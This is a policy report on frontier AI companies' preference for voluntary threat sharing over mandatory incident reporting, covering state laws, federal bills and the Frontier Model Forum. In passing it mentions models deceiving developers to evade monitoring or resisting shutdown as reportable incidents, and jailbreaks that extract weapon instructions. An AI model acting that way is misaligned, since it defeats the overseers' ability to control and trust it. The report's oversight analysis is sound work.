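# Why AI companies have favored voluntary threat sharing over mandatory reporting to governments

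## Voluntary sharing, incident reporting and reporting users to the police

Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) tend to learn of threats before governments do. They see outsiders attack their models, they test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, and their staff sometimes read conversations in which a user appears to be planning violence. Since 2023, most large US developers have preferred to share what they learn voluntarily, with each other and with government agencies, and have been less supportive of laws that would require them to share it. The preference was never uniform, and a company's position can depend on the date and the kind of information at issue. In 2026, for example, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting.

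People use the word "reporting" for at least three different acts, and it helps to have a concrete case of each.

Information sharing is an ongoing exchange between AI companies about threats to their models. For example, a security team that finds a new jailbreak, meaning a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards, can send the method to rival companies so they can check their own models. No US frontier AI law requires this sharing. Six large developers do it under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded nonprofit.

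Incident reporting is one-way: a company formally notifies an authority, and only when an event meets criteria set in advance. For example, if a model escapes its developer's control and someone is hurt, the developer reports to a state agency what happened and when. California law already requires this within 15 days, and New York and Illinois will require incident reporting starting in January 2027.

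The last case is a law-enforcement referral. A company reviewer reads a series of chats in which a user describes plans to shoot people at a school, and the company calls the police. Unlike an incident report, which concerns a model, a referral concerns a customer, and the company makes one whenever staff judge the danger real enough. The state frontier AI laws do not require referrals, which leaves the decision largely to company policy, as OpenAI's critics pointed out after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

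A disclosure to a government agency can count as information sharing rather than incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) classifies a developer's informal briefing to an agency on a new capability or early test results as sharing, because no event or legal duty prompted it. The brief warns that confusing sharing with reporting produces channels that are too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. It also covers incident response, the work of containing an incident under way, but does not discuss referring users to the police.

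### The White House commitments of 2023

The best-known voluntary pledge dates from 21 July 2023, when President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises, including a two-sentence one on sharing information. The companies promise to share what they know about "managing AI risks" with one another and with governments, academics and civil society groups. They also promise to share safety best practices and "information on attempts to circumvent safeguards", and to work together on technical problems.

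So the pledge clearly covers the jailbreak case, but it does not mention formal incident notices or reporting users to the police. It also names no agency to receive information and sets no deadline.

The July text was narrower than the announcement suggested. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it covered only models more powerful overall than the existing industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so products already on the market were excluded. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.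 Nobody was assigned to check whether they did, and there was no penalty for failing.

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text, and scored all 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of them scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 items. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six FMF members took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies, though large developers also publish far more documentation for scorers to find.

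On information sharing the results were lopsided:

- All 16 companies belonged to some forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Nine companies (56.3%) showed evidence of sharing with other companies.
- Seven (43.8%) belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, mostly the FMF.
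- Two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, showed evidence of sharing non-public information with government, on the strength of agreements that gave the AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

The 14 companies in the last figure may still have briefed agencies confidentially, since the researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves. The companies had never promised to publish proof of their sharing. The researchers also gave no credit for testifying to Congress or belonging to the consortium, because they found no evidence that companies shared private information there. The scores are therefore better understood as minimums. They do show that, 17 months after the first signatures, an outsider could not tell whether most signatories had kept their pledge to share information with the government. An earlier review by *MIT Technology Review*, which Wang and colleagues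 cite, questioned the seven original signatories directly and also found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on testing or watermarking.

### Three state laws

State legislators took this unevenness as a reason to act. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), lawmakers acknowledge that the major developers voluntarily publish safety frameworks, but conclude that reporting must be mandatory and standardized because not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same passage. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that it be amended. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the text close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Illinois General Assembly's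 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in early July 2026.

All three apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All three also require a report of any "critical safety incident" and define the term the same way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition |
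| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
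| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | January 2026 | Enforcement from January 2027 | January 2027 |

The definition covers four events:

1. Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), and death or bodily injury results.
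2. A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. The laws define this as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

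Only the fourth can arise before anyone is harmed, so the duty is much narrower than its name suggests. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not require a report under any of the three laws. Finding a dangerous capability in testing does not require a report either, although large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

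Gluck (2026) observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's "reasonable belief" standard can require a developer to act before it has confirmed any harm. California's deadline runs from discovery and leaves about two weeks for investigation. A developer that operates in both states will have to meet the shorter deadline.

Every frontier developer must report, but only "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face civil penalties for failing to do so. The penalties are also light. For a company just over that threshold, a first penalty could be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. In each state, only the Attorney General can bring the case.

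Journalists cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests, but officials may pass them to other parts of government. California and Illinois require officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before doing so, while New York leaves this to the office's discretion. None of the three laws prohibits using a report as evidence against the company that filed it.

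Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard, on the reasoning that frontier developers will operate in all three states. Under each statute, the state can accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Illinois also requires the federal law to mandate independent audits.

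### The AI Incident Reporting Act

On 25 June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a candidate for such a federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). He argues, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, that the United States has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. In July 2026 the bill was with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and had one sponsor and no amendments, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

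The bill would require developers to report "reportable activity" to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that it had occurred. The Secretary would decide by regulation which models and developers to cover, and would require faster reports where serious harm was imminent or under way. The penalty could be up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

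Its triggers are much broader than the states'. They include a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights whether or not anyone is hurt, and attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success. A developer would also have to report that a model could materially help with cyberattacks on important infrastructure or with building chemical or biological weapons, at a level that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Near misses count if only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented the harm.

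In exchange, the bill offers protections that the state laws lack. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no government could use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The protection covers the report but not the underlying conduct, so a plaintiff who proved the same facts with independent evidence could still win. Officials could still use a report to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty.

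The bill has no clause displacing state reporting laws, and it would fit awkwardly with the equivalence rules described above. Its seven-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days but looser than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and it requires no audits. A developer might therefore satisfy California by reporting to Commerce and still owe separate reports to the other two states. The FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal from July 2026, comes closer to those two states' timetable, with a 72-hour deadline according to the essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

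### Where misuse by users falls

The state laws require developers to report misuse by a user only in extreme cases. If a model gave someone expert-level help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to report it if mass casualties followed, but not if the help was caught before anyone was harmed. Cyberattacks count only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so an attack in which a hacker directs the model step by step seems to fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident, however large the damage. The 24-hour rule mentions law enforcement, but it applies only once such an incident exists, and a user who merely talks about killing people has not caused one.

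Moran's bill would cover somewhat more cases. If a user extracted workable instructions for a nerve agent but had no intention of making it, that would probably qualify as a near miss, because the bill expressly mentions harm that failed to occur only for lack of "capability or intent on the part of a user". The report would have to include any known or suspected threat actor, and Commerce could pass it to law enforcement. But the bill's reporting requirement still depends on what the model can do. If a user told a chatbot about a plan to attack a school with an ordinary gun, neither the bill nor the three state laws would require the company to tell anyone, because the plan reveals nothing new about the model.

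## The Frontier Model Forum and the fear that reporting duties discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs the most developed scheme for voluntary threat sharing among AI companies, and has published a detailed argument that badly designed reporting duties could damage that sharing. The argument is based on disclosure chilling, in which fear of penalties, lawsuits or publicity leads companies to look for fewer problems or to tell fewer people about the ones they find.

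### How the agreement works

Before the six members signed the agreement in March 2025, staff at the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They also tried out the idea on material that members were already publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies.

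Members can share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model without authorization or to manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind an attack, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
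- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The scope is deliberately narrow, and a user's plan for an ordinary shooting falls outside it.

Only member companies may receive the information. They may use it for nine safety or security purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in its May 2026 brief. Members can improve their threat detection, monitoring and safeguards. They can check their own systems for the same weakness, prepare for incidents, design safety tests, do safety research and write internal safety policies. They can also change how they train a model, if the aim is to close a known safety gap.

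Suppose testers at one company find a jailbreak that gets several companies' models to give instructions for growing a dangerous virus. They send it to the other members through the FMF's confidential channel. A second company confirms that the jailbreak works on its model and creates training examples that teach the model to refuse. It also adds the jailbreak to the tests it runs before each release. It is not allowed to use the information to build a better coding product.

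These limits on use probably do much to reduce the legal risks of sharing. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to exchange prices or product plans, since they could use the exchange to avoid competing. A jailbreak report can also reveal how a company's safeguards work, which the company may regard as a trade secret. If recipients can use a report only for safety, the sender gives away less and the exchange looks less like collusion. The FMF says that its legal and technical design protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but it has not published the agreement itself, so outsiders cannot check how.

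### What the FMF has reported

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could help either a researcher or an attacker. In its May brief, the FMF made a slightly stronger claim, crediting the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

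It is hard to know how much weight to put on this, because the Frontier Model Forum has not published the number of items shared, a detailed example of one, or a breakdown of which companies contribute and which mostly receive. It also has not explained what happens to members that break the rules on using shared information or that share nothing. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a jailbreak lets others use it, but a yearly count by category would reveal little sensitive information.

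The best-documented case of sharing concerns adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's stronger model, against the rival's terms of service. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect attempts at distillation by Chinese competitors.

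AI companies have a real safety reason to cooperate against distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that a copy can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. But distillation also costs the American companies money, so they would have reason to cooperate even if they cared nothing about safety. The case therefore shows that rivals can share information when their commercial interests align. It is much weaker evidence that a company would share an embarrassing finding about its own model, which is the information a government would most want.

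Governments do not appear to receive anything directly through the agreement. The February update listed channels with governments among its future priorities, to be built "as needed", and in May the FMF was still exploring what it might appropriately share with them. In slides for a workshop that month at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the FMF said it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

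Agencies also learn about models by testing them. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. These agreements are also voluntary, but they give officials direct access to a model, so officials don't have to rely on the developer to decide that a finding is worth passing on.

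### The case against broad reporting duties

The Frontier Model Forum's argument starts from the fact that a company tells its rivals about a weakness because it expects to hear about theirs. The company can stop sharing at any time without anyone outside noticing. In its May brief, the Forum argues that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear that it will expose them to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm.

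A reporting duty could discourage sharing because many early findings are ambiguous. An engineer might see a model behave in a way that could be deception or a fault in the test, and want to ask counterparts at other companies whether they have seen it too. That message would be a dated record of when the company first had grounds for concern. If the law requires a report within 72 hours of "reasonable belief", the company's lawyers may tell the engineer not to send it. The FMF advises keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, so that taking part in a sharing forum does not by itself trigger a duty to report. Otherwise, it argues, companies "will rationally limit what they share".

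The FMF's other main worry is that if the definition of an incident is too broad, companies will protect themselves by reporting everything, and officials will struggle to find the few reports that matter. Companies will also interpret a vague definition differently, so nobody will be able to compare the results. For this reason the FMF would leave most near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. It also wants deadlines that leave time for analysis, because a company that must explain the cause of an incident within days may guess. A legislature could address that concern by asking for a short first notice and a fuller report later.

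In *The AI Security Landscape*, presented to a House cybersecurity subcommittee in June, FMF executive director Chris Meserole (2026) urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to prioritize "signal rather than volume". He also asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies can exchange under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public might be able to obtain sensitive information that companies voluntarily give to an agency. He did not discuss mandatory reporting.

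One remark in the testimony raises doubts about relying on voluntary channels. Meserole told the subcommittee that the hacking abilities of the newest models had followed a predictable trend for nearly two years, but that policymakers' awareness of it had been "relatively low". This suggests that three years of voluntary commitments and private briefings had left many officials poorly informed. It does not prove that companies withheld anything, since much of the evidence for the trend was public.

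In the brief, the FMF does accept incident reporting, provided that the law defines incidents precisely, ties them to concrete thresholds or harms, and draws on advice from the companies that will have to report. The FMF also has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole declined to advocate specific measures, saying that it needs to remain a trusted source. Still, the FMF gets its funding from companies that would have to report, and its advice to keep definitions narrow suits them.

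The argument hardly applies to the state laws described earlier, because they cover very little of what FMF members exchange. It applies more plausibly to Representative Moran's bill, whose broader triggers overlap heavily with the FMF's categories. The bill's evidence protection covers reports to Commerce but not messages to rival companies, so a plaintiff could presumably still use those messages.

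### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers helps separate the effects of liability from those of a duty to report. It treats sharing with other companies and reporting to the government as the same act.

A company that finds a threat might gain a benefit of 1 from sharing it, perhaps in goodwill or useful information from others. If sharing also carries a 10% chance of a lawsuit or scandal that would cause a loss of 20, the expected loss is 2. Sharing is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 and silence is worth 0, so the company stays silent, even if other people would have gained far more than it stood to lose.

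Now suppose a safe harbor cuts the possible loss from 20 to 5. The expected loss falls to 0.5, sharing has a net value of +0.5, and the company shares voluntarily.

Suppose instead that there is no safe harbor, but the law requires a report, and a company that doesn't report has a 30% chance of paying a fine of 10. Not reporting now costs 3 on average and reporting still costs 1, so the company reports. But a company that never found the threat has nothing to report and pays nothing, so companies have a financial reason not to look for threats.

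| Rule | Finds the threat and shares | Finds the threat and stays silent | Never looks | Best choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −1 | 0 | 0 | Silence, or not looking |
| Safe harbor only | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | Look and share |
| Duty only | −1 | −3 | 0 | Not looking |
| Duty and safe harbor | +0.5 | −3 | 0 | Look and share |

So the fear that a reporting duty would discourage sharing is a serious objection if the duty comes without protection, but adding protection makes the objection much weaker. A legislature could also require companies to monitor for threats and penalize those that don't.

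The example leaves out companies' own reasons to look for problems. A developer that finds a jailbreak can fix its model before customers or journalists find it. If that early fix is worth more than 1 after subtracting the cost of searching, the company will keep looking even under a duty with no safe harbor. I expect this to hold for common jailbreaks, but less reliably for rare dangers that would mostly harm strangers.

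The company's choice also depends on enforcement. If the chance of a fine were 5% instead of 30%, staying silent would cost the company only 0.5 on average, and it would rather risk the fine than report.

### Evidence from cybersecurity and aviation

The best evidence that reporting duties discourage companies from sharing would be a case in which voluntary sharing fell after a new duty took effect. None of the three closest precedents is such a case. Experience in aviation suggests that people are more willing to report when they are protected for doing so, and a 2015 cybersecurity law offers weaker evidence for the same point. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents mostly shows how long it can take to define an incident.

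The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the model for many proposals to protect sharing about AI. It shields companies that share technical information about cyber threats with each other or with the government. Mondaq's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* lists its protections, including immunity from liability, an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment of business information, and a rule that sharing does not forfeit attorney-client privilege. Companies share by choice, though the Act does require federal agencies to share, as Lawfare explains.

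The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* records that Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again until Congress extended it on 3 February. Another short renewal expires on 11 December 2026, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Thirty-five business groups have asked for a ten-year renewal. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long renewal to limit government pressure over online speech, an issue that has little to do with whether the protections work.

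The lapse does not seem to have done the great damage that the law's supporters predicted. The think tank CNAS (2026) quoted a legislative staffer who thought the flow of threat information might fall by 80 to 90 percent. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding their sharing.

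This is one person's impression, and there seems to be no published count to check it against. But Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act, so he had reason to report a collapse if he had seen one. The lapses were also short. Companies with contracts and working relationships in place could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protections, and one Senate bill would have made them retroactive. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the protections disappeared for good. At most, it suggests that legal protection matters more for getting companies to start sharing than for getting them to continue. If so, protection could matter more in AI, where the FMF still hopes to bring in companies beyond its six members.

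The one large measured drop in sharing happened while the Act's protections were fully in force and without any new reporting duty. The number of indicators passing through the government's automated exchange fell by 96% from 2020 to 2022. The American Security Project attributes this to a key federal agency that stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns.

Aviation has combined mandatory reporting with a protected voluntary channel for decades. US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. For lesser events, pilots, controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run the system since 1976 because people were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish them. NASA removes identifying details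 before adding reports to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, although the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

People have filed well over a million of these reports, so they clearly can be candid about near misses even when they have a duty to report accidents. The division of labor is also close to what the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) recommends, and its brief names aviation as an industry to learn from. But the comparison is limited because the aviation system mainly protects individuals who fear for their licenses, whereas a frontier developer is a company worried about lawsuits and market share. NASA is also a public body that publishes what it learns, while the FMF answers to the companies whose information it handles.

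The third precedent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which requires organizations such as pipeline operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress passed it after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) recounts that the government had been relying on voluntary cooperation and lacked a clear picture of threats to US networks. By then, the 2015 Act's safe harbor had protected companies for more than six years, and Congress still concluded that the government was not hearing enough. This suggests that a safe harbor is not enough on its own.

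CIRCIA's reporting duty has not yet taken effect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. The final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that four years after CIRCIA passed, a reportable incident still has no settled definition, and warns that the term "critical safety incident" could cause similar trouble in AI.

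That supports the FMF's view that definitions are difficult, though they should be easier to write for AI. CIRCIA's definitions have to work for hospitals, pipelines and water utilities, while the institute counts roughly five frontier labs. Three states have already agreed on a definition of a critical safety incident, mainly by keeping it narrow.

CIRCIA may eventually provide the missing direct test. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to the cybersecurity agency, and everyone else can do so voluntarily, with some protection against disclosure. Once CIRCIA's reporting duty starts, researchers could compare how often companies volunteered information about events below the mandatory threshold before and after the change. If those reports largely stopped, the fear that reporting duties discourage sharing would have much better support than it has today.

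## Liability, competition and state laws: what AI companies asked of Washington in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, AI developers sent the Trump administration comments on its planned AI Action Plan, at the request of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They said little about the fear that reporting duties discourage sharing, and more about liability, state laws and competition with China. The comments show what each developer wanted from the federal government before any state had passed a frontier AI law.

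### The March 2025 submissions

In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025), then the company's vice president of global affairs, suggested that the Commerce Department oversee a single "front door" through which developers would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities. Developers would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts, strong protection for any information they shared, and liability protections. The liability protections would include federal preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state rules on the security of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom had already vetoed.

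Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked for preemption, but did not offer cooperation in exchange. Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in building or using an AI system should be liable for that step. A developer often cannot see what a business customer does with its model, so Google concluded that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". It also opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or show adversaries how to jailbreak models, but asked for more threat sharing with industry.

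Google's principle works well for a model that another company runs on its own servers, but less well for a chatbot that Google runs itself. Google controls that chatbot and can monitor how people use it, so by its own reasoning it should be responsible for at least the monitoring.

Anthropic (2025) asked for something closer to threat reporting, with classified and unclassified channels between AI developers and the intelligence agencies, modeled on the centers through which banks and power companies already exchange warnings. The channels would carry news of cyberattacks and observations of "malicious use of models, especially by foreign actors". Anthropic also accepted that the law should require developers to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security, but it wanted the government to build the capacity to gather that evidence first. Its security proposals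 do not mention state laws.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) supported voluntary government evaluations before and after a model's release, and better information sharing among national security agencies. It did not ask for federal preemption of state laws. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta spent most of its submission arguing for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies set the world's standard.

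The companies agreed on voluntary cooperation, but OpenAI wanted it to bring legal relief, while Anthropic wanted it to provide a working channel to intelligence agencies. Only Anthropic named a condition for accepting a new legal duty, and that duty was to test models, not to report incidents.

### How a report can be used against the company that files it

Suppose a developer tells an agency in March that its model helped testers plan an attack on a water system. In June an attacker exploits the same weakness, people fall ill, and they sue. To prove negligence, they generally have to show that the company could have foreseen the harm and did not take reasonable care. The March report is strong evidence that the company could have foreseen it. Even if the report is exempt from public records requests, their lawyers can demand it during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must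 hand over relevant documents.

A report can also reach officials with power over the company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California's Attorney General can pass on incident reports. The Attorney General is also the official who can sue for penalties.

Critics have already used a developer's disclosures this way. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had followed its own published safety plan. OpenAI answered that the plan did not require the safeguards in question, because the model had not been shown to work autonomously over long periods, and cited its published test results. It had also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability. If a company published less, both it and its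 critics would have less evidence to cite in such a dispute.

However, reporting adds less risk than it seems to, because the plaintiffs in the water case could also demand the testers' emails and the minutes of the meeting where managers discussed the finding. Those documents exist whether or not the company files a report, and a jury may judge a company more harshly if it knew of a danger and told nobody.

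### Why relief from liability can weaken safety

Representative Moran's bill protects a company's report by barring anyone from using it as evidence. OpenAI's 2025 proposal leaned toward a different kind of protection, shielding the company from paying for the harm, although it did not say how far its "liability protections" would extend beyond preemption.

Suppose a monitoring system costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The system reduces expected harm by $5 million a year, so it is worth buying.

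| Rule | Chance that victims can make the company pay | Company's expected saving from monitoring | Does it buy the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 100% | $5 million | Yes |
| Report barred as evidence | 60% | $3 million | Yes |
| Immunity | 0% | $0 | No |

Even if the report is barred as evidence, the company still has a financial reason to spend $2 million on the system as long as victims can win more than 40% of the time, because 40% of the $5 million in expected damages is $2 million. Immunity would completely remove the incentive that liability creates. In practice, liability is not the only incentive, since the company would also fear losing customers, and it is an imperfect one, since a small developer might go bankrupt before paying $1 billion.

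In spring 2026, Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for incidents that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety plan and must not have caused the incident "intentionally or recklessly". The bill had no means of enforcing the plan. OpenAI backed the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

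Anthropic opposed the Illinois liability shield bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, that included an incident reporting system. Two law professors also criticized the shield. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on a company's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

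The recklessness test could also discourage developers from looking for dangers, even though the law is meant to encourage openness. Recklessness usually means ignoring a risk that one knows about, so a developer that never looked for a danger would keep its immunity more easily than one that found the danger and reported it.

That July, Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, as its frontier law. By then OpenAI had changed its public position. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for federal legislation, says liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". It asks for legal certainty when developers share threat intelligence and lessons from incidents with each other. That request is much easier to defend because it protects sharing without limiting victims' claims.

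### Competition with China and the cost of many state laws

The competitiveness argument combines the cost of following many different state laws with the separate cost of a duty to report incidents.

As of late 2026, only three state statutes cover frontier incident reporting, and they are similar enough that a developer could write one report within 72 hours and send it to each state. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in US states by March 2025, and by August OpenAI (2025) was warning of a "patchwork" drawn from about 1,000. These totals include every kind of AI bill, and most bills never become law. Preempting frontier safety laws would not simplify the rules on other subjects, and OpenAI's own blueprint would leave youth protection, electricity and AI education to the states.

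Neither OpenAI nor Google estimated the cost of compliance when it asked for preemption. As a rough illustration, ten full-time staff at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, which is 0.8% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a tiny fraction for the largest developers. Safeguards cost much more. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". However, OpenAI was describing the cost of preventing incidents, not of reporting them.

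OpenAI argued in 2025 that state rules help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom, Lehane (2025) said that Chinese companies would benefit from rules that burden their US competitors "with inconsistent standards". This is plausible for laws that delay releases or require a different safety process in each state. But companies file incident reports after the event, so requiring them would not delay releases and would give Chinese rivals little advantage.

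A leak would be more serious. An agency that stored detailed accounts of how each leading model's safeguards had failed would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The voluntary "front door" that OpenAI proposed would have carried the same risk, since it would also have collected sensitive findings from several developers. That risk is a good reason to limit the technical detail in reports and secure the channel, whether or not the law requires companies to use it.

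The letter also weakens the broader claim that safety duties harm competitiveness. In it, OpenAI said it intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which, by the company's account, contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. The company was therefore objecting mainly to duplication.

### What Washington did

The administration adopted much of what the companies wanted on sharing and created no reporting duty. The July 2025 Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share threat information across critical infrastructure sectors. Federal agencies would also tell companies about known AI vulnerabilities and add AI to their incident response plans. Much of this information would go from the government to industry,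 the opposite direction from a reporting duty.

Preemption of state AI laws proved harder to obtain. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The Action Plan then directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, though it included a promise not to interfere with "prudent laws". President Trump later signed an executive order discouraging state regulation. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the order outrageous and said his law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 submission that only Congress can preempt state law.

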